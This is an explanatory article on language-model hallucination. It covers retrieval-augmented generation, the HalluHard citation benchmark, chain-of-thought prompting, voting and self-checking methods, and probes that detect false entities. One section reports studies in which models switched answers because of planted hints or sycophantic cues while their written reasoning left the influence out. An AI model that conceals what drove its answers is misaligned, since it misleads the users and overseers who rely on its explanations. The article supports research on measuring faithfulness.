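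Arora and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained 4B model on AbstentionBench, which mixes answerable questions with ones that have no good answer, for example because they omit necessary information or contain a false premise. The test's F1 score combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. The model scored 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 and 0.677 at *c* = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for Alibaba's post-trained version of Qwen3-4B.

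The higher score is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears. About 45% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that declined everything would score roughly 0.62 on the pooled questions. This comparison is inexact because the published scores are averages over 20 datasets with different proportions of unanswerable questions. The benchmark also treats declining an answerable question as a mistake, even when the question is too hard for the model, whereas GracefulRL trains models to decline such questions.

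## What does retrieval fix, and which errors remain?

Retrieval lets a language model read a fact instead of recalling it. With web search, leading models invent far fewer references and answer most questions about obscure facts correctly. But they often cite real pages that don't support their claims, and they tend to guess when the search doesn't find the information they need.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

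Lewis, Perez and colleagues gave the method its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Their system answered questions from Wikipedia in five steps:

1. The researchers split a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 into passages of 100 words, about 21 million in all.
2. A neural network converted each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Passages on similar subjects get similar embeddings.
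3. When a question arrived, another network converted it into an embedding too. The system scored every passage by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, then kept the passages with the highest scores (five or ten of them during training).
4. The system joined each of these passages to the question in the language model's input.
5. The language model generated an answer from the combined text.

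Different passages can lead to different answers, so the system combined them with a weighted sum:

P(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ P(*z* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *z*)

- *x* is the question, *y* is a possible answer and *z* is a passage. The sum runs over the passages that the system kept.
- P(*z* | *x*) is the retrieval probability, which grows exponentially with the passage's score.
- P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that the language model gives to the answer after reading the question and that passage.

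Suppose a search for Agnes Tolley's date of birth keeps three passages with scores of 3.0, 2.3 and 1.2. Their retrieval probabilities are then about 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Passage | Retrieval probability | Model's probability for 14 March | Model's probability for 14 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographical dictionary with the right date | 60% | 90% | 2% |
| Local history page with the misprint | 30% | 5% | 90% |
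| Page about a different Agnes Tolley | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The right date gets a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 56%, and the misprint gets about 28%. The local history page has this much influence because it matches the question well, and the formula doesn't measure whether a passage is true.

Lewis and colleagues trained the question network and the language model together on pairs of questions and answers, without specifying which passages to retrieve. When a passage made the right answer more probable, training raised that passage's score. The system could therefore learn what kind of passage tends to be useful, but it could not detect a misprint on a particular page.

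Many later systems put several passages into the input together and leave the model to weigh them. In the newest ones, the model also runs its own searches. It writes a query, reads the results, checks whether they are enough and, if not, tries another. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop like this to check other models' claims. Its program searches up to five times for each claim, gets five candidate sources each time, opens a few in full and keeps about 1,500 words of the most relevant text.

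A model that searches in a loop can recover from a poor first query, which the 2020 system could not do. But the model now also decides which results to open and when to stop searching, and it can get either decision wrong.

### What retrieval fixes

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, but developers can add a document to a searchable collection at any time. Lewis and colleagues showed that they could update their system's knowledge by replacing its copy of Wikipedia, with no retraining. The same approach lets a model answer from text it wasn't trained on, such as yesterday's news or a company's internal files.

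Retrieval also helps with facts that appear only once or twice in the training text. A model may never learn a birthday from a single mention, but retrieval can supply it if the search finds that mention. On Natural Questions, the system built by Lewis and colleagues gave the expected answer 44.5% of the time. The best model without retrieval in their comparison scored 36.6%, although it had 11 billion parameters and their answer-writing model had 400 million.

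Current systems score close to the maximum on some tests of this kind. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5's reasoning version, with web search, correctly answered 95.1% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test where about 3% of the reference answers are wrong. Web search also reduces errors in longer answers. On FActScore, which checks the individual claims in biographies, the same model's error rate was 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it, according to two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

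Errors are more common in everyday use than in biography tests. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% to 12.9% of claims were incorrect across four models, and 4.8% to 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. One likely reason for the difference is that biography tests concern people with plenty of web coverage, whereas users ask about a wider range of topics. OpenAI was also measuring its own products, and newer models have since replaced all four.

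Finally, retrieval can give readers a source to check. When a model answers from its weights, it can't identify where it learned Tolley's birthday. If it retrieves a page instead, it can link to that page, though the link helps only if the page supports the answer.

### Dividing the errors between search and reading

A retrieval system can fail because the search missed the necessary passage or because the model misused a passage that the search found. If the search succeeds with probability *h*, the overall error rate is

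*h* × (error rate when found) + (1 − *h*) × (error rate when missed)

Suppose the search finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the model answers wrongly 5% of the time when it has the passage and 60% of the time when it doesn't. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%. More than half of the errors come from the 10% of questions where the search failed.

The formula also shows how much each kind of improvement would help. In this example, halving the number of failed searches lowers the error rate to 7.75%. Teaching the model to abstain on half of the questions it would get wrong after a failed search lowers it to 7.5%. Halving the errors the model makes when it has the right passage lowers it to 8.25%. Even a perfect search would leave an error rate of 5%, which might be too high for medical or legal work.

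The system that Lewis and colleagues built was right on only 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Later models store more facts and do better on such questions, but this makes it harder to tell whether a right answer came from the documents or from memory.

### When the passages do not contain the answer

Even a relevant passage may not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

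By this definition, a passage with the wrong answer can still be sufficient. The misprinted local history page is sufficient for the question about Tolley's birthday because it gives a clear date. Joren and colleagues chose the definition so that a program could apply it while a system is running, before anyone knows the right answer. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied it, the model agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

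They then used Gemini to sort questions from three datasets by whether the context was sufficient, and compared how models answered each group. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining up to four facts, the context was insufficient for 55.4%, even though the dataset supplies the passages. The leading models of 2024 answered well when the context was sufficient. When it was not, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained more than Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

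Retrieval may encourage guessing. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without retrieved passages to 52% with them, and GPT-4o's fell from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context makes a model more confident. The drops don't prove this, because a model should abstain less when the passages contain the answer. Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, but it may have declined every question without passages because of how the instructions were worded, so its drop is weak evidence about retrieval. The wrong answers that models gave with insufficient context are better evidence of overconfidence.

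Making the system abstain whenever its context is insufficient would prevent some errors but also lose correct answers. The leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, partly from knowledge stored in their parameters and partly because a passage can fill one gap in what the model knows without containing the whole answer. If 55% of questions have insufficient context, abstaining on all of them would lose at least 19 correct answers per 100 questions.

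Joren and colleagues instead trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from whether the context was sufficient and how confident the language model said it was. The system abstained when the predicted risk of error was too high. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised accuracy on the questions the system answered by as much as 10 percentage points for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA. It made no difference for the same model on MuSiQue, where only 18.4% of its answers were right to begin with. Fine-tuning models on examples of "I don't know" was less successful, since they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

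These models are now old, and newer ones can search again when a passage falls short, but only if they detect the problem. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more on the invented items and guessed more on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item appears in the training text enough to prompt an answer but too little to make it right. A model that decides whether to search might therefore fail to search for the obscure facts it needs to check.

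### Real sources cited for claims they do not make

HalluHard, from researchers at EPFL in Switzerland and two institutes in Tübingen, tests whether the sources that models cite support their claims. It has 950 opening questions in four domains:

- The 250 legal questions mostly come from a 2025 Stanford study of AI legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. The rest are based on past California bar exams.
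- The 250 research questions are based on papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers are well known, with more than 1,000 citations, and half are obscure, with between 5 and 30.
- The 250 medical questions are based on published clinical guidelines.
- The 200 programming questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

After the model answers, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. The checking program samples up to five cited claims from each answer and tests whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

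Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the checker looks in them for packages, functions and settings that do not exist. An answer with even one such error counts as a hallucination. To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 opening questions from each of the other three domains, for a total of 500 conversations per model across all four domains.

The table gives the percentage of claims, or of answers for programming, that failed.

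| Model | Web search | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | off | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | on | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | off | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | on | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Claude with search had the lowest average failure rate of the 17 configurations tested. Search cut its failure rate by almost two-thirds on research and medical questions, but by only about a quarter on legal ones. With search, Claude failed slightly more often on programming questions, and GPT-5.2 failed slightly more often on legal ones. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance, but search showed no clear benefit in either case.

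For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of error separately. With search, Claude's reference errors fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and its content errors, where the source did not support the claim, fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2's reference errors fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, and its content errors from 73.8% to 51.6%. Many claims have both errors, because a source that does not exist can't support a claim. The next table divides the claims into non-overlapping groups, using figures calculated from the published ones.

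| Model | Web search | Wrong reference | Right reference, unsupported claim | Right reference, supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | off | 39% | 45% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | on | 7% | 23% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | off | 28% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | on | 6% | 46% | 47% |

Search removed most of GPT-5.2's wrong references, but the share of claims that misreported a real source hardly changed. These errors are harder to catch than an invented reference because the reader has to read the source to find them. In one of the researchers' examples, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper says that the answers should not change over time.

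One possible cause is that the models could not open PDF files from the search results. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, so the models may have had only a paper's title and a short extract. Claude cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which Fan and colleagues think probably explains the difference in the two models' content errors. If so, part of Claude's advantage came from choosing sources that were easier to read.

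### How strict is the test?

HalluHard measures whether claims are grounded in their sources, so a failure rate of 30% probably means that fewer than 30% of Claude's claims were false. Under its instructions for legal claims, which resemble those for research and medicine, the checker fails a claim if the source supports only part of it, and fails a reference if any stated detail, such as the year, is wrong. A true statement with an imperfect citation therefore counts as a hallucination.

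The checker also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students judged more than 120 claims from research answers. The checker agreed with their joint verdict on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content judgements, where the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but Claude's fall from 84% to 30% on research questions is too large to come from the checker's errors.

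The questions are deliberately difficult, and the models had to cite sources throughout, which gave them many chances to fail. In the three domains with citations, failure rates rose in later turns. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer to a research question reappeared later in the conversation. A single question on a familiar subject should produce fewer errors. The tested models date from August to December 2025, so the results do not show how well models from late 2026 would do.

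### When a source conflicts with what the model has learned

A model that reads a retrieved passage still uses what it learned in training, so the probability of an answer depends on both the passage and the model's weights. Lewis and colleagues noticed this when their system wrote quiz questions about Ernest Hemingway. It relied on a retrieved passage for the first word of a book title, then completed the title from its weights.

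When a retrieved passage conflicts with what the model learned in training, the model can go wrong by ignoring a correct source or by trusting a mistaken one. If a page reports the result of last week's election, the model should accept it over its training. But if a page misprints Tolley's birthday and the model remembers the right one, it would do better to point out the discrepancy.

How often a model should trust the source over its own memory depends on how reliable both are. Suppose the memory is right about 70% of the time for such facts and the source about 95%, with independent errors. Only the source is right in 0.95 × 0.3 = 28.5% of cases, and only the memory in 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5%. When they disagree and one is right, the source is therefore the one to trust about eight times out of nine. If the source is a forum that is right only 60% of the time, the figures become 18% and 28%,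 and the memory is the better choice.

To choose well between its own knowledge and a retrieved source, a model would need a fair estimate of how reliable each is. Poor calibration makes its estimate of its own reliability untrustworthy. Post-training can distort the choice further. For example, models sometimes soften or reverse a document's claims in a summary because those claims conflict with accepted views.

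Always following the source would be simpler, and it suits some uses. A lawyer who asks what a contract says wants the contract's wording, even if it contains a mistake. But a general search assistant that always followed its sources would repeat every error in the text it retrieves.

### When the sources are bad

Web search ranks pages partly by how well they match a query, but a page that matches well can still be outdated, wrong or about someone else. In *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected factual questions for which web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. Models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4.1, answered almost none of the hardest set correctly. The researchers chose that set for its difficulty, so the result doesn't show how often people ask such questions.

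Searching more does not always help. If five websites have copied the misprinted date from the local history page, a model that searches for confirmation will find it five times. A careful researcher would try to trace the date to a parish register, but a model that reads only short extracts from search results may have no evidence that the pages share an origin.

Some bad sources now come from language models. A search can return a published, apparently respectable paper that contains a fabricated reference, and a model that relies on the paper may repeat the reference.

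### Was Marcus right about retrieval?

In February 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expected retrieval to reduce language models' hallucinations somewhat but not to come close to eliminating them. Several technology leaders were presenting retrieval as the answer to hallucination at the time.

Marcus based part of his case on examples that readers had sent him. ChatGPT had once falsely claimed that he had a pet chicken. When asked about the chicken, Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which searched the web, answered correctly but linked to an unrelated essay and suggested places to eat chicken. Richard Self, a lecturer, asked a retrieval system about himself. In one attempt, it confused him with someone of the same name. In another, it found relevant pages about him and then declared the whole account to be fiction. These anecdotes can't show how common such errors were, but HalluHard later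 measured one of these errors, citations that do not support the answer.

Drawing on the computer scientist Ernest Davis, Marcus also argued more generally that reliable retrieval needs a tool that can decide very accurately whether a model's output means the same as a trustworthy text. He saw no reason to think that such a tool existed or that it would be easier to build than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability in all areas. In his view, the tool would have to translate language into a logical form that a computer could check against databases and reason about, which AI researchers had attempted for decades with limited success.

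His forecast has held up better than this argument. Two years after he wrote, hallucination had not disappeared, and the best configuration on HalluHard still had an average failure rate of about 30%. But "somewhat" was too pessimistic for some tasks. Search halved Claude's average failure rate and removed about four-fifths of the wrong references in its research answers.

The comparison tool that Marcus thought might require AGI now exists in a rough form. HalluHard's checker agreed with the human verdict on about 88% of content judgements, not far below the 92.5% agreement between the two human judges. Developers also use similar checkers during training to penalise answers that contradict retrieved documents. None of this required translating language into logic. However, 88% may not be enough, since Marcus asked for very high accuracy.

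Even an imperfect checker could help a lot if a system used it to filter answers before showing them. About 30 of every 100 research claims Claude makes with search lack support. If a checker judged 88% of both supported and unsupported claims correctly, it would remove about 26 of the 30 unsupported claims and wrongly discard about 8 of the 70 supported ones. Roughly 5% of the remaining claims would still be unsupported, which is a large improvement on 30% but far from the reliability of a calculator, the comparison Marcus makes. This estimate is optimistic if the checker tends to miss the subtlest errors, which readers are also most likely to miss.

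Marcus quotes another objection, from the physicist Mehmet Süzen, who asked why anyone would need a language model if retrieval worked as advertised. Lewis and colleagues found in 2020 that their system could use passages that contained clues to an answer but not the answer itself, which a program that only copies text cannot do. This suggests that the language model is useful because it combines and rephrases what the search finds, but that ability also allows it to write claims that its sources do not support.

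## Do a model's written explanations make its answers more reliable?

Language models solve more multi-step problems when they write out their working before they answer. The working helps much less with facts the model never learned. It can also leave out what led the model to its answer, and it can persuade readers to accept a wrong answer.

### Working before the answer

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight solved problems before each new question, with the steps of every solution written out. In one problem, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. The steps are that two cans of three make six balls, and five plus six is 11. A model given such examples writes similar steps for the new question.

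Once the model has written that the two cans hold six balls, it can use that number in the next step instead of doing the whole sum at once. Reasoning models write such chains of thought without being shown examples.

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models more than doubled their scores when they wrote out a chain of thought before answering. On problems that needed only one operation, scores rose only slightly or fell. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

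Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content and position of the reasoning steps mattered. When the model wrote only a row of dots before its answer, or gave the answer before the steps, it did about as well on GSM8K as with no steps. So an explanation that a chatbot adds after its answer may be informative, but it doesn't improve that answer.

Chain-of-thought reasoning can make answers less reliable when a question mainly requires recall. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked Llama 2 70B Chat to list people of a given profession born in a given city. Telling the model to think step by step raised the average number of correct names per list from 0.55 to 0.75, but it also raised the average number of wrong names from 3.93 to 8.92.

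Newer reasoning models show a similar divide. Reasoning removed most of DeepSeek V3.2's errors on Hu and colleagues' questions about scientists, where the model had often already learned the facts it needed. But on HalluHard, which requires models to supply and cite specialised facts, DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Reasoning generally reduced hallucination on HalluHard, but additional reasoning did not reliably help, because the models then wrote longer answers containing more claims that could be wrong.

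### Voting over several chains

A single mistake in a chain of thought can make the final answer wrong. In self-consistency, the model writes several chains for the same question, choosing tokens with some randomness, and the software keeps the most common final answer.

Suppose Agnes Tolley collects 12 plants a day for five days and then loses 8. A model writes five chains of reasoning, which end in 52, 60, 52, 68 and 52. The 60 comes from leaving out the lost plants and the 68 from adding them. The right answer, 52, wins with three votes, and the two wrong answers get one each.

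*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) compared a vote over 40 chains of thought with a single chain in which PaLM 540B always chose the most probable token.

| Test | One chain | Vote over 40 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that combine facts) | 75.3% | 81.6% |
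| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 79.0% | 80.7% |

Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its chain did not improve the results. PaLM assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong chains, so agreement between chains provided information that these probabilities did not.

Voting assumes that wrong chains rarely reach the same answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes two cases in which it works. If each chain has more than a 50% chance of being right, a large enough vote will almost always be right. If the chance is only 30%, the right answer can still win if the wrong chains are spread across many different answers. For example, if the other 70% is split evenly among seven wrong answers, a vote of 40 chains gives the right answer about 12 votes and each wrong answer about 4.

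The next table shows what happens when every mistaken chain gives the same wrong answer. The figures come from the binomial formula.

| Chance that one chain is right | Vote over 5 right | Vote over 41 right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | about 90% |
| 40% | 32% | about 10% |

On questions of the second kind, each extra chain makes the result worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes accuracy as rising steadily with the number of chains, which can be true of a whole test but isn't true of every question in it. The chains all come from the same weights, so a misconception that causes an error in one is likely to cause it in the others, as happened with most of the confident errors that Huang and colleagues resampled.

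Voting can't supply Tolley's birthday if it never appeared in the model's training data, but the guesses will tend to differ, and the software can treat that disagreement as a reason to abstain. Voting also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, and generating 40 chains takes roughly 40 times as much computation as generating one.

### Checking whether explanations fit together

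A vote counts final answers regardless of whether the reasons behind them make sense. *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-3's reasons often did not make sense. For example, GPT-3 accepted both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero".

Maieutic prompting, named after Socrates' method of questioning, looks for the answer most consistent with the statements the model labels true. The model first generates explanations for why a statement might be true and why it might be false. The software then has the model label each explanation and its negation as true or false. An explanation is usable if the two labels differ. If they match, the model generates further explanations for that explanation, and the software drops any branch that is still inconsistent after two levels.

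Each usable explanation *E* gets a belief weight:

(P(true | *E*) − P(true | not *E*)) / (P(true | *E*) + P(true | not *E*))

The weight is 0.8 if the model gives "true" a probability of 90% for *E* and 10% for its negation, and zero if it gives 90% to both. A second weight measures how much more likely the model is to write the explanation for one answer than for the opposite answer.

One of the examples in the paper is the statement that Captain Kirk is part of *Star Wars*. With invented weights, the constraints might be:

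- Kirk is a character in *Star Trek* (0.8).
- If he is, the statement is false (0.9).
- Kirk travels through space in a starship (0.2).
- If he does, the statement is true (0.6).

A solver finds the set of true and false labels that maximizes the total weight of the satisfied constraints. Labeling the statement false satisfies every constraint except the third, the weak one about the starship, for a total of 2.3. Labeling it true gives at most 1.7, so the solver answers "false". It drops the starship constraint, even though that constraint was true, because it selects only for total weight.

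With GPT-3, the method correctly judged 72.5% of the development questions in Com2Sense, a test of common sense, compared with 61.4% for voting and 58.1% for direct answers. On CREAK, which tests claims about well-known people and things, the figures were 85.2%, 70.5% and 60.3%. Some of the improvement came from a separate model that Jung and colleagues used to detect contradictions between explanations. The method also handles only true-or-false questions, and a set of statements can be consistent but false. If GPT-3 had learned an incorrect biography of Tolley with consistent dates, the solver would have confirmed it.

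### Check questions and self-correction

Dhuliawala and colleagues had the model test its own draft against facts it could recall separately. Their method, chain-of-verification, has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would check the claims in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft to fit the answers.

In one example, a chatbot lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answers Chicago, and it leaves her out of the revised list. The chatbot had the correct birthplace stored but didn't use it when writing the first list.

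The check works best when the model can't see its draft while answering the check questions, because models tend to repeat errors in their input. On the lists of people by profession and birthplace, Llama 65B's share of correct names rose from 17% to 29% when it wrote and answered the questions in one pass, and to 36% when it answered them without the draft.

Most of that improvement came from listing fewer names. Wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The method did better on factual questions with several short answers each, where the model found more of the right answers and made fewer errors. The model could not look anything up in either test, so a check question about a fact missing from its weights would only have produced another guess.

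A simpler approach is to ask the model to review its answer and fix any mistakes. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that such reviews tended to lower accuracy on reasoning problems when the model got no outside feedback. A review can hurt a model that is usually right because there are more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a review that fixes a quarter of the wrong ones and spoils a tenth of the right ones gains 5 correct answers and loses 8.

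Reviewing also did badly on factual questions in the 2026 tests by Huang, Li and colleagues, which used a small model without long reasoning. Current reasoning models can do much better when an answer can be checked against the question itself, as in the logic puzzles that Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used.

### Correct explanations and faithful ones

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness to the model's computation from its plausibility to a human reader and from its usefulness. Correctness is a separate property. If a model leaves out the lost plants, writes "12 × 5 = 60" and answers 60, its explanation is wrong but may faithfully show how it made the error. If it picks option C because a user favoured C, then justifies the choice with accurate botany, its explanation is unfaithful even if every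 sentence is correct.

Mistakes in a model's written reasoning are useful for catching wrong answers. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that led LaMDA 137B to right answers on GSM8K, and found sound reasoning in 48. They also read 50 that led to wrong answers. Of these, 27 contained serious errors of understanding or coherence, and the other 23 had only minor mistakes, such as a miscalculation.

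In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) studied how models explain their answers to questions about short texts. The explanations often misstated the text or failed to support the answers, but answers were more likely to be right when their explanations were sound. A flawed explanation is therefore some reason to doubt an answer, at least when the reader can check the explanation against the text.

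### Do models mention the hints they use?

Faithfulness is harder to check because nobody can read a model's reasons directly from its computations. Researchers instead change something that should affect the answer and see whether the explanation mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

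Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the idea to models that write long chains of thought. The researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured one option. In most cases where the hint changed the answer, the chain of thought did not acknowledge the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version of this test. A model answers a question, and the researchers then add a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different option, chosen at random. They score only the questions on which the model switches to the professor's option, because nothing shows that the hint affected the others. If the model switches on 40 of 100 questions and its chain of thought mentions the professor on 10 of those 40, the faithfulness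 score is 25%.

Another kind of test alters the chain of thought itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study of Claude models in which researchers cut chains short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the part they changed.

Later work has been somewhat more encouraging. *Lie to Me* reports that the reasoning models QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek R1 were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but this comparison used only hints that invited sycophancy, on a single set of exam questions. Other researchers found that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than its final answer. If so, users who see only the answer, or a summary of the reasoning, are reading the less faithful text.

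### What an incomplete explanation can still show

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes the usual reading of the hint tests and argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint. A few sentences can't describe everything that affected a model's computation. The professor's opinion might lead the model to recall a fact in favour of option C, and that fact might then decide the answer. A chain that mentions only the fact would be incomplete, but the fact would still have contributed to the answer. Conversely, a chain can mention a hint that had no effect on the reasoning. The paper's experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so it's unclear how far the argument applies to large reasoning models.

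How much an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader checking a sum can follow the steps and find the error, regardless of how the model produced them. Omissions matter more when the reader wants to know whether a user's opinion swayed the model, because chains of thought tend to leave that out.

The invented figures from the hint test show how little such a reader learns when a chain of thought doesn't mention the professor. The hint changed 40 of the 100 answers. If the model mentions the professor in 10 of those cases and no others, a mention shows that the hint changed the answer. But the hint also changed 30 of the 90 answers without a mention, so the lack of a mention lowers the chance of influence only from 40% to 33%. Researchers who want to rule out an influence have to test for it directly, by removing the hint or by looking at signals inside the model.

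### What explanations do to readers

Explanations can make readers better overall at judging whether to trust an answer but worse at catching errors. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time. Without explanations, readers accept 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. They now correctly judge whether to trust an answer 78% of the time, up from 68%, but catch only 30% of the errors, down from 60%.

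In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si and colleagues (2024) asked people to check claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or passages from a search. People using the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing arguments for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, but it did not work significantly better than showing the passages.

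In an experiment by Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State, the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Liao and Sundar think a conversational style weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and judgement. Giving users a way to verify the information helped make them more sceptical.

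Scepticism is useful only if people doubt true answers less than the false ones that resemble them. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested this with 419 people, who rated true answers, answers with a minor hallucination and answers with a major one. People found the minor hallucinations more believable than the major ones. A warning about possible errors helped them detect hallucinations without significantly reducing their trust in the true answers. However, the participants had been asked to judge accuracy, and the warning may help less when people see it under every reply and are reading for some other purpose.

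## Can signals inside a model reveal or prevent false statements?

Readers often miss plausible false statements, but the computations that produce them can differ measurably from those that produce true ones. Simple classifiers trained on these computations detect many invented names and dates as a model writes them. They also raise false alarms, and they are worse at detecting errors that a model makes consistently.

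### How researchers train a probe

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe turns this list into a score. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). Suppose there were only two activations, 0.5 and 2.0, with weights of −1 and 1.2 and a constant of −0.5. The total would be 1.4, and the probe would estimate an 80% chance that the token belongs to a false statement.

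Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find made-up names, dates and citations, which they call entities. They worked mainly with two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, in four steps:

1. The models wrote long answers to questions about people, court cases and scientific topics, and short answers to trivia questions.
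2. For the long answers, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and marked each entity as supported or unsupported.
3. The researchers recorded the activations at a layer about 95% of the way through the model and adjusted the probe's weights to make its scores fit the labels.
4. They tested the probe on new questions, including two kinds that it had not seen in training, medical questions and mathematics problems.

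Often only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last two digits. Training therefore rewarded the probe for giving a high score to at least one token of a false entity and low scores to every token of a true one.

The labels contain errors. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When the researchers planted known errors in passages based on Wikipedia, the labelling process found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the entities they had left unchanged. The process also counted an entity as hallucinated if the search found too little information, so it could mislabel entities that were correct but obscure.

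### Why a good detector can raise many false alarms

Researchers usually rate a detector by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen false statement higher than a randomly chosen true one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe reached 0.87. A version that also trains adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights, reached 0.90.

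Despite its AUC of 0.90, the stronger probe caught only about 70% of the false entities when it wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones. Its usefulness at those rates depends on how many entities are false. The table applies both rates to 1,000 entities.

| False entities per 1,000 | False ones flagged | True ones flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 99 | 7% |
| 50 | 35 | 95 | 27% |
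| 300 | 210 | 70 | 75% |

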